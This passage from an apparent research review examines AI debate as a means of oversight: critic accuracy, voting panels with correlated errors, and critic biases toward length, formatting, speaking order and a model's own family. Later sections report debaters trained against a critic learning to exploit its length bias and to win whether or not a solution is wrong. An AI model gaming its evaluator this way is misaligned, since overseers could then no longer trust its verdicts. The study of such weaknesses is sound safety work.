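Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the critic. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in capability to Claude Opus 4.5 to gain much from its arguments, while the open models may be too weak to follow them. This would agree with Kenton and colleagues' results, but debate helped the people in the study, who knew less about the subjects than any of the commercial models. The experiment also didn't separate the capability gap from other differences between critics.

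A simpler explanation is that debate helps when it supplies facts the critic lacks. People who had never heard that Concorde carried passengers could learn it from a debate, but a model that has read thousands of pages about Concorde would already know it. The critic in the clinic debate would be more like those people, because no model has seen the appointment records in training. But it also couldn't use its own knowledge to catch an invented figure.

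### Critics that start with the wrong belief

The versions with assigned beliefs test whether a debate can correct an AI critic that starts out mistaken. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate.

| Critic | True belief assigned | False belief assigned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
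| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

Debate helped every critic that was assigned a true belief. Among critics assigned a false belief, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed, and the other two, including GPT-5.2, became even less accurate. GPT-5.2 had gained the most from debate when it had no assigned belief, so debate can help a critic under one prompt and make it less accurate under another.

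Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when its belief was false. A critic that partly defers to the only advocate it hears would show this pattern, since the advocate was right half the time.

These results may reflect role-playing more than belief. The model had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept giving the wrong answer might have been persuaded but stayed in character. In practice, a critic's mistaken beliefs come from its training rather than from instructions to hold them.

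The assigned belief also distorted the critics' confidence. In the researchers' panel experiments, critics were 4 to 13 points more confident when their answer matched the assigned belief. When that belief was true, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% to 89% of the time. When it was false, this happened only 10% to 37% of the time, so low confidence was the better sign of a right answer. A rule that ends a debate once the critic is confident would therefore tend to end it while a critic with a false belief still had the wrong answer.

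*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of prior beliefs, had more encouraging results. It used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people are more likely to have firm opinions, and sorted critics by whether those critics began with mainstream or sceptical views. According to Carro and colleagues, debate outperformed consultancy, and AI critics with assigned personas were more accurate than both people and AI critics without personas. In Carro and colleagues' own experiment, critics with assigned beliefs ended only about as accurate as people. The two studies assigned beliefs in similar ways, so the difference may depend on how closely each model followed its assigned role.

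### Do more critics help?

If one critic is often wrong, we can ask several and take a vote. Carro and colleagues tested this with people by sorting verdicts they had already collected into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The gain from before to after the debate was statistically significant with both methods.

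Weighting by confidence made little difference, adding two groups to those that were right before the debate and two to those that were right after it. In a separate experiment, discussion didn't measurably improve accuracy either. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their confidence rose by about five points.

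For AI critics, none of the voting methods produced a significant gain. The critics were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs.

| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three critics, vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Seven critics, vote | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| Three critics, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| Seven critics, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% |

This was a very hard test for voting, because most of the critics had a true belief in half the panels and a false one in the other half, and the majority was always larger by just one critic. With three critics and a plain vote, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 95.5% in panels with a true majority and stayed at 12.1% in those with a false majority. Unless the debate changed the critics' minds, average accuracy across all the panels had to stay near 50%. The experiment shows that voting can't correct a panel in which most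 critics share the same false belief. It is much weaker evidence about panels whose members make ordinary, scattered mistakes.

Requiring the critics to agree lowered accuracy the most. The majority was right in 49.0% of three-critic panels after the debate, but 44.0% of panels gave the right answer after a discussion that had to end in consensus.

### Why shared errors cancel the benefit of voting

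Suppose each critic on a panel is right in 80% of debates. If three critics vote and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

Now suppose that 12% of debates contain an argument that misleads every critic. To be right in 80% of debates overall, each critic must be right in 0.80 / 0.88, or 90.9%, of the others. If errors in those other debates are independent, a majority of three is right in 97.7% of them. It is always wrong in the misleading 12%, so its overall accuracy is

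0.88 × 0.977 = 0.860.

| Number of critics | Independent errors | 12% of debates mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 87.8% |
| As many as you like | approaches 100% | never above 88% |

Voting removes only the errors that the critics don't share.

In this example, the correlation between two critics' errors is about 0.55. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which are newer than the critics in Carro and colleagues' study. These three chose the better of two responses to a prompt, with no debate. On 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, they were right 92% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93.3% of the time. The three count as about 1.4 independent critics under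 the formula for correlated votes.

On 300 pairs from another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the same critics averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%. A majority vote can score lower than the average critic if two critics often make the same mistake and outvote the one that is right.

Using critics from different companies didn't make their errors more independent. On RewardBench, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The most accurate models had the most correlated errors, perhaps because the questions they still get wrong are hard or misleading for all of them.

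For the same reason, agreement among many critics is weaker evidence than it appears. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine critics decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On one set of 1,000 items, their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single critic 71.8%. A majority vote of independent critics with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, whereas independent critics would almost never have made a unanimous mistake. The answers counted as correct were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

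More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. The result was similar for smaller models in *SLMJury* (2026), where the best of ten three-critic panels scored 89.61% and the best single critic scored 89.55%. Groups of critics that debated one another scored 0.69 to 3.29 points below their strongest member.

### Critics that share a model and the evidence

A panel can also discuss a question instead of just voting on it. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) built a panel from three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. Each read a claim and some evidence and decided whether the evidence supported the claim. They gave their verdicts separately, read one another's arguments, and answered again. Fixed rules then combined their verdicts.

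Across six benchmarks, the panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points lower than a single critic's to 8.5 points higher. Two of the differences were reliable gains, one was a reliable loss, and three could be chance. One of the reliable gains, of 2.0 points, has almost no practical value, because the panel was only 50.5% accurate on that benchmark. Half the claims there were supported, but the panel recognised only 3.8% of them and rejected nearly all the rest.

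The single critic was GPT-5 mini, a different model from the one used in the panel, so the comparison can't show what discussion adds. The 8.5-point gain came from VitaminC, a set of claims paired with slightly edited Wikipedia text, on which the panel scored 85.3% and GPT-5 mini scored 76.8%. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single critic instead, it scored 90.9%. Ji reports that model's lead over the panel as only 1.3 points, so the panel's score in that comparison must have been different. Measuring the effect of discussion would require one copy of GPT-5.5 Chat to judge the same claims alone.

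Comparisons within the panel are more informative. Second-round arguments were usually very similar to what the critics had read in the first round. Accuracy changed mostly because the panel became more or less willing to accept claims, which helped when the single critic had erred in the opposite direction. On VitaminC, for example, the panel accepted 76.4% of the supported claims, up from 58.4%, and rejected the others about as often as before.

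The critics were less independent than their different roles suggest. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the domain expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the benchmark. The sceptic's errors were more distinct on some benchmarks, where their correlation with the advocate's was as low as 0.29. By the same formula as before, the three critics were equivalent to between about 1.1 and 1.4 independent ones.

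The sceptic's independence also had little effect on the verdict. The sceptic had a veto, but it applied only when no two critics agreed. If the advocate and the domain expert made the same mistake, they formed a majority that the sceptic could not overrule.

Rewriting the critics' instructions didn't remove their common errors. Ji tried seven alternative versions on 120 new examples. The best raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, but the critics misjudged 49 examples under all eight versions, including the original. All three critics also read the same evidence, so discussion couldn't fill any gaps in it.

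### The case for diverse juries

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a critic's systematic errors, and that a jury whose members have different weaknesses may reduce this risk. They also predict that a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias, which is what Carro and colleagues found with copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

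Carro and colleagues also tested mixed panels of seven critics, drawn at random from five models and given different personas. Discussion after the debate raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, a significant gain, while panels made only of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels had started at 61.3% before the debate, so half of their gain only recovered accuracy they had lost during it. The personas may also account for some of the difference between the two kinds of panel. The researchers didn't test a plain vote in mixed panels, which would take less computation than discussion.

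Adding different critics to a panel helps less if they are weaker. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, whose errors were nearly unrelated to those of the leading models. This raised the panel's equivalent number of independent critics from 1.9 to 3.8, but its majority vote scored 91.5% on RewardBench, only slightly above the 90.0% of the six leading models and below the 93.3% of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so their votes added many new errors along with some independence.

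A jury may be more useful when debaters are training against it. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued fixed statements and didn't learn from the verdicts, so their experiment measures how a jury does on average. A debater in training can try many false arguments and keep whichever works. Suppose each argument has a 20% chance of fooling any given critic, and the debater tries ten. Against one critic, or three that are always fooled by the same arguments, the chance that at least one argument succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the three critics' errors are independent, each argument has only a 10.4% chance of fooling a majority, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 67%. A debater with enough attempts would still be likely to get a false argument past the jury.

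## What sways a critic besides the truth?

A critic is biased when its mistakes consistently favour one kind of side. Bias does more harm than random mistakes, because running more debates doesn't average it out and a debater that discovers it can win without being right.

### Persuasive styles, tested on people

The most direct test of biases in AI debates measured human verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University had language models debate four detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side set the scene, made its argument and gave a rebuttal.

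The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases:

- **Anchoring:** judging later information by whatever came first.
- **Length:** treating a longer case as a better one.
- **Jargon:** taking technical or legal language as a sign of expertise.
- **Overlooked fallacies:** accepting flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.

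The other side's speeches stayed the same. Each story had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones (four biases, two sides, two versions), for a total of 68 debates across all stories.

AI critics only screened the manipulated debates. Six models judged each one, and the researchers kept a debate if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They regenerated the rest. The verdicts in the results came from 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

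On average, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If people would otherwise split evenly, about 59% would choose the side that used one. The side accusing an innocent suspect used the manipulations as often as the side accusing the culprit.

| Style | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% confidence interval |
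|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Overlooked fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single style had a statistically significant effect, and the four effects didn't differ measurably from one another, so the experiment shows that the styles work as a group but not which of them work. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so length may not explain all of the first figure. Because the researchers kept only debates that had already swayed a model, ordinary padding or jargon may have less effect on people.

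Noticing the manipulation may help a judge resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, they were asked about manipulation after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

### Speaking order

The first speaker can frame a dispute in a way that shapes how a judge interprets everything afterwards, and the last speaker can make points that nobody answers. Which advantage is larger seems to depend on the judge.

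In the detective debates, people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63% of the verdicts in one group of debates and 59% in the other. But Liu and colleagues kept the same speaking order within each story. The culprit's accuser went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could partly reflect which suspects looked guilty, and four stories are too few to rule that out.

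*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found the opposite bias in an AI critic, GPT-3.5, which favoured whichever side spoke last. Newer models vary widely. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Leading models and reasoning models generally had the least position bias, and small, cheap models had the most.

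*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five language models from 2026 as critics and found no position bias in any of them. But *BayesJudge* (2026) did find position bias. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries of news articles, its choice depended on their order in 908 cases. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 of those and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had just 142 such cases and a much weaker preference for the second summary.

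These experiments compare finished answers, which researchers can present in either order. Speeches in a debate respond to earlier ones, so putting the second speech first can make the transcript nonsensical. If both debaters write at the same time, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, the critic can read the speeches within each round in either order.

But reading both orders doesn't always make a critic more accurate. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models compare answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. On MT-Bench, this raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points. The table shows accuracy on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has distracting surface appeal.

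| Critic | One order | Both orders | One order, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |

Every LLMBar question has a better answer, so a tie always counts as a mistake. If a critic is right in one order and wrong in the other, reading both orders produces a tie, while a single reading might have been scored as correct. The lower scores therefore come mostly from how the method handles disagreement. In a debate, the critic could ask for another round when its two verdicts disagree.

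### Length and formatting

A longer answer often contains more, so length is a reasonable clue to quality unless the text is padded. To separate length from content, Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to almost three times their length without adding facts. A fair critic should call each original and its expanded version a tie. Another set of pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold text.

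In the table, 0 means no overall preference, 1 means the critic always chose the longer or formatted version, and −1 means it always chose the other.

| Critic | Preference for the longer version | Preference for the formatted version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

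The direction of length bias differs by model family. The Llama and Gemini models favoured padding, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly against it. Claude's net difference was only six pairs out of 50, which is weak evidence that it prefers short answers, but its result is clearly unlike those for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five models usually chose the complete version over one that had lost more than half of its text, so they could recognise useful length.

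*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found length bias in all five of its newer critics. Position bias may have faded faster because developers can measure and correct it by swapping the order of two answers. To correct length bias, they have to decide how much detail an answer should have.

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests, and readability doesn't seem to justify an effect that large. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

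Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference for formatting from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. None of the methods Soumik tried reduced length bias in every model. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models ranked the arguments in online debates and were less accurate on longer arguments. Worked examples combined with step-by-step reasoning mostly removed this loss of accuracy, which isn't the same as a preference for long arguments.

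In a debate, the designer can control the text before the critic sees it, rather than rely on the critic to ignore formatting and length. A program can remove all formatting and hold both sides to the same word limit.

### Jargon, anchors and missing evidence

There is less evidence on how jargon, anchoring and overlooked fallacies affect AI critics. The closest evidence on jargon comes from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, which found that signs of authority still swayed the 2026 models, as did emotional tone. Some changes of tone reversed nearly every critic's verdict and others reversed almost none, so a panel of different models would often be swayed together.

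An AI critic that sees its own earlier scores, as D3's critic does, can also anchor on them. Hiding the old scores would remove that anchor, though the critic would still see the opening speeches in the transcript.

Accepting a fallacy means giving credit to a conclusion without adequate support. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested an extreme case of this with models that scored answers to questions about images. They deleted the question and replaced the image with a black one, leaving the critic with a fluent answer to nothing. A reliable critic should then give close to the lowest score. They measured how far each score fell as a share of the largest possible fall:

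(*original score* − *new score*) / (*original score* − 1)

The average was 0.99 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning turned on, but only 0.20 for GPT-5.1. At GPT-5.1's rate, an answer that had scored 9 out of 10 would still score about 7.4. In the clinic debate, a critic like GPT-5.1 might give high marks to a well-written account of the appointment records even if nobody had supplied the records.

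Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before they decide, as some courts do with checklists. They didn't test this on debates, but they found that people who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A ledger of premises would direct an AI critic's attention in a similar way, because the critic has to name what supports each premise before marking it.

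### The critic's own model family

A critic may prefer text from its own model, or a related one, because the wording and reasoning are familiar. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines this explanation by recording how predictable each response is to the critic that scores it.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tests whether critics favour their own answers by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank other critics give it. Counting how often a model prefers its own answers can't establish bias, because those answers may be better. On medical questions, every critic ranked its own answer more favourably than the other critics did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, ranked them higher than the others did.

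Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, even though the earlier experiment with false labels found that labels alone can sway a critic. Anonymizing transcripts is still worthwhile because removing the names takes almost no effort.

Difficult questions can also make self-preference look larger than it is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a critic often misses the errors in its own answer because the question is hard. If a critic prefers its own wrong answer 60% of the time, and an equally capable model's wrong answer 55% of the time on the same questions, only the five-point difference is evidence of self-preference.

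The bias persists with such controls. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, adjusted for each critic's strictness and the quality of each model's responses. Critics from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families were still modestly more lenient towards models from their own family.

These results support Liang and colleagues' advice against using a critic that runs on the same model as only one of the debaters, and they extend that advice to models from the same family.

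### Prior belief

A critic that already has an answer may demand more evidence from one side than the other. Some of this is reasonable, since a surprising claim needs better support. It becomes a bias when the critic has no good basis for its answer or when no argument could change that answer. Carro and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by assigning false beliefs to critics, although those critics were following instructions.

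A critic's prior beliefs can sway it more when a question has no agreed answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that the critic's beliefs played a significant role in its debates on subjective questions. The study couldn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether those beliefs led the critic to wrong verdicts.

Choosing a different model won't help if most models lean toward the same answer. Asking the critic for its answer before the debate at least reveals that leaning, and a system can then require more support for a verdict that repeats it. For example, a critic that tends to answer that every scheduling tool works should have to cite a part of the transcript that addresses the reminders before it upholds the clinic claim.

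### Confident and agreeing groups

A critic goes wrong when it gives weight to agreement that isn't independent, or to confidence without reasons. Some critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments made this kind of mistake when they summarised the opposing debater's claims as if they were testimony.

Simply telling the best models that most people prefer one answer no longer sways them much. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found no bias toward the majority's answer in its five critics from 2026. Reading other critics' arguments may have a stronger effect.

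Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether debate among critics reduces their biases. One critic compared two answers and gave its verdict. A second model, whose instructions encouraged it to disagree, challenged that verdict for up to three rounds. The researchers repeated the process with the answers swapped, with one answer padded, with a note that most people preferred one of them, and with an instruction to reason first. They counted how many verdicts stayed the same.

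The table shows the share of MT-Bench verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. The challenger was a copy of the same model.

| Critic | Alone | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 81.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |

The other three tests showed the same general pattern. Consistency fell sharply after the first round of argument and didn't return to its earlier level. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate among critics amplifies their biases.

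That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The measure counts every changed verdict, whatever the direction, so it can't distinguish a stronger preference for one position from more erratic verdicts, which a challenger encouraged to disagree could easily produce. In either case, verdicts that depend more on presentation are less useful.

Letting a critic read several independent verdicts worked better than having it argue over them. Overall consistency stayed within about two points of a single critic's, and larger groups sometimes improved it. On a second set of answers, GPT-4o-mini's consistency under swapping rose from 79.3% to 85.4% when it wrote its own verdict after reading four others.

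A challenger without the bias also helped. GPT-4o-mini's consistency on MT-Bench reached 83.1% after three rounds with a model altered to be unaffected by the order of the answers, compared with 64.8% when it argued with a copy of itself. So discussion can reduce the bias as well as spread it, but only if at least one participant starts without it.

### How a bias ends a debate too soon

In a debate of fixed length, a biased critic can still revise its scores when new evidence arrives. A stopping rule can end the debate before then, and it does so most often when the bias has already given one side a lead.

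Suppose the critic ends a debate when one side leads by at least two points. After the first round the two sides are evenly matched, and the gap between their scores varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2. A fair critic stops about 32% of these debates, with each side ahead in half of them. If the critic adds one point to the first speaker's score, it stops about 38% of the debates, and the first speaker is ahead in 82% of those.

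A critic's bias towards one speaker does more harm to Wald's test. In the earlier example, the gap averaged one point in favour of whichever side was right, and each point of lead added half a point to the running total. Suppose the critic leans one point towards the first speaker, and the test was fitted without accounting for this. When the first speaker is right, the average gap doubles and the debate ends sooner. When the first speaker is wrong, the average gap is zero, so the total is equally likely to reach either boundary. If the debate can continue until the total reaches a boundary, the verdict in those debates is wrong half the time instead of about 5% of the time.

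Fitting the test on debates with the same speaking order would correct this, but only until the order changes.

Length bias can grow as a debate continues. A debater who writes 300 words a turn against an opponent's 200 is 100 words ahead after one round and 300 ahead after three. If the critic rereads the whole transcript and rewards length, that side's lead in score widens every round, as it would if that side's evidence were accumulating.

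Stopping when the debaters agree has a similar problem, because the first speaker can shape the agreement. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one take turns answering multiple-choice questions for four rounds, then took a majority vote. Only the first model to speak answered without reading the others' answers. The researchers looked at questions where the strong and weak models had disagreed beforehand and the group ended with one of those two answers.

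| Strong model speaks | Group adopted its answer | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Last | 58.8% | 66.4% |

The models and questions were the same in both conditions, so moving the strong model from first to last lowered its influence by 21 points. Telling it to be less agreeable restored 9.6 of those points and raised accuracy by 1.6 points, while telling it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. Xu and colleagues didn't test early stopping, but ending the debate at the first agreement would leave less time for a later speaker to overturn a mistaken first answer.

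A critic's confidence is an unreliable safeguard. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, AI critics were consistently overconfident, as measured by their token probabilities, while people were underconfident. A confidence cut-off that suits human judges would let an AI critic stop the debate too early.

Reading the verdict from the first token can also make a critic look more sensitive to the order of the answers than it is. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs of answers for which the critic didn't begin its response with a verdict. Swapping the answers reversed the verdict 89.7% of the time when they forced one from the first token's probabilities, but 47.5% of the time when they let the critic finish writing. Overall accuracy barely differed between the two methods in most conditions, so checking accuracy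 alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

To guard against order bias with little extra computation, the critic can read the two sides in both orders only when it is about to stop, and continue if the verdicts differ. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), critics were right on 47% to 51% of the pairs where their preference changed with the order, no better than guessing, and on 60% to 69% of the others. The researchers could also predict many of these reversals from the model's internal activity during a single reading, which would avoid the second reading but requires access to the model's internals. Neither method detects a bias towards length or jargon, since a padded speech is just as long in either position.

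### When debaters train against the critic

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which styles to use, but debaters that train against a critic can discover its weaknesses themselves, because training rewards whatever wins. Discovering these weaknesses can lead to reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model both to write solutions to competition-style maths problems and to argue against them, with a weaker model as the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the opposing debater's speeches grew much longer, and it won almost every debate by exploiting the critic's bias towards longer speeches. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training will teach debaters to exploit the critic unless designers restrict them.

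With the limits in place, debate reduced reward hacking. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on problems it hadn't trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Critic reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Critic also reads the opposing debater's objection | 74.7% |
| Program checks the answer | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the critic alone and the true answers. The researchers consider the results after accuracy peaked more important. Without an opposing debater, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, but with one, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy steady is much safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

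Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) had a less reassuring result in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They also trained debaters on maths problems, mainly with a small Llama model as the critic. The solutions became more accurate, and with this weak critic they improved more than they did without an opposing debater. But the critic increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the opposing debater had learned to win whether or not the solution contained an error. This happened more slowly and to a lesser degree with a stronger critic.

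Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse because training depends on differences in reward. If the critic accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive four times as much reward on average as wrong ones. That may be acceptable if developers want only a model that writes better solutions, but it would be a serious failure in a system that returns the critic's verdict to a user.

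Wells and colleagues blame two features of their rules: the opposing debater always gained from a rejection, and it always spoke last. These can't be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' main experiment shared both features and its critic stayed accurate for much longer. The two experiments differed in word limits, models and problem difficulty. Wells and colleagues report a single training run for each condition and describe their results as preliminary, so the cause is still uncertain.

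Some training results are more encouraging. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that the critic's accuracy rose by four points after debate training, but training a model to persuade the critic unopposed produced no such gain. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-*n* experiment also found that an opposing debater helped when selection favoured solutions the critic overrated.

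Asking the critic to compare two solutions didn't provide the same protection as a debater who looks for the error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expected a correct solution to make a wrong one beside it easier to spot, but the model learned to exploit this critic faster than it did a critic that scored a single solution.

The debater also made little progress when the researchers rewarded it for bringing the critic to the correct verdict, perhaps because the critic was inconsistent or tended to stick to its first judgment. The model learned to judge solutions reasonably well itself when it was rewarded for doing that instead.

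They also found that the ability to win the critic's approval carried over to new problems more readily than mathematical skill did. A likely reason is that a critic makes the same kinds of mistake on many questions, while each maths problem needs its own solution. A debater that finds a weakness in the critic on a few training questions may therefore be able to use it on almost any question that critic judges.

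## How can a critic be tested before its scores are trusted?

A biased critic can look dependable because it makes the same mistakes every time, so a test has to measure reliability and validity separately. Reliability is how consistently a critic gives the same score to the same debate, and validity is how well its scores track what matters, such as which side is right.

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) found a wide gap between AI critics' and clinicians' ratings in Rwanda. Five AI critics and six clinicians rated answers to community health workers' questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. When an AI critic rated the same answers twice, the average weighted kappa between its two sets of scores was 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The average was 0.22 between an AI critic and a clinician, and 0.32 between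 two clinicians.

A critic counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The best critic, Claude Opus 4.1, passed on 4 of the 11 criteria, and the best weighted panel passed on 5. GPT-5 was too harsh on 8 criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on 8. All five critics gave almost every answer full marks for avoiding demographic bias, although the clinicians had found some bias.

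*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) similarly reports that its two critics repeated their exact scores 97.3% and 92.3% of the time but agreed less well with people.

The steps below start with the cheapest checks. Unless a sentence names a study, the figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

### Step 1: Read the same debate again

A critic's verdicts can change between identical runs even when its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, is zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four critics ten times each at temperature zero on the same pairs of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% overall, but about 40% on the pairs where its verdict varied at all. The likely cause is that providers process many users' requests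 together, which slightly alters the calculations, but Ayyagari didn't test this.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

A useful statistic is the chance that two readings of the same debate give different verdicts. If *k* of *R* readings favour one side, that chance is

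2*k*(*R* − *k*) / (*R*(*R* − 1)).

Suppose a critic reads 200 debates five times each. It gives the same verdict all five times on 170 debates, splits 4–1 on 20 and splits 3–2 on 10. In a 4–1 split, 4 of the 10 possible pairs of readings disagree, and in a 3–2 split, 6 of the 10 do. The average disagreement rate across all 200 debates is therefore (20 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6) / 200, or 7%. Among the 30 debates with any disagreement, it is 47%.

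Ayyagari recommends at least five readings, though five will still miss some unstable verdicts. If a critic gives the opposite verdict 10% of the time on some debate, five readings have only a 41% chance of revealing it.

The side scores need the same check, because a stopping rule may depend on them. If one side leads by 0.4 points on average and single readings of that lead have a standard deviation of 0.5, the other side will come out ahead in about 21% of readings.

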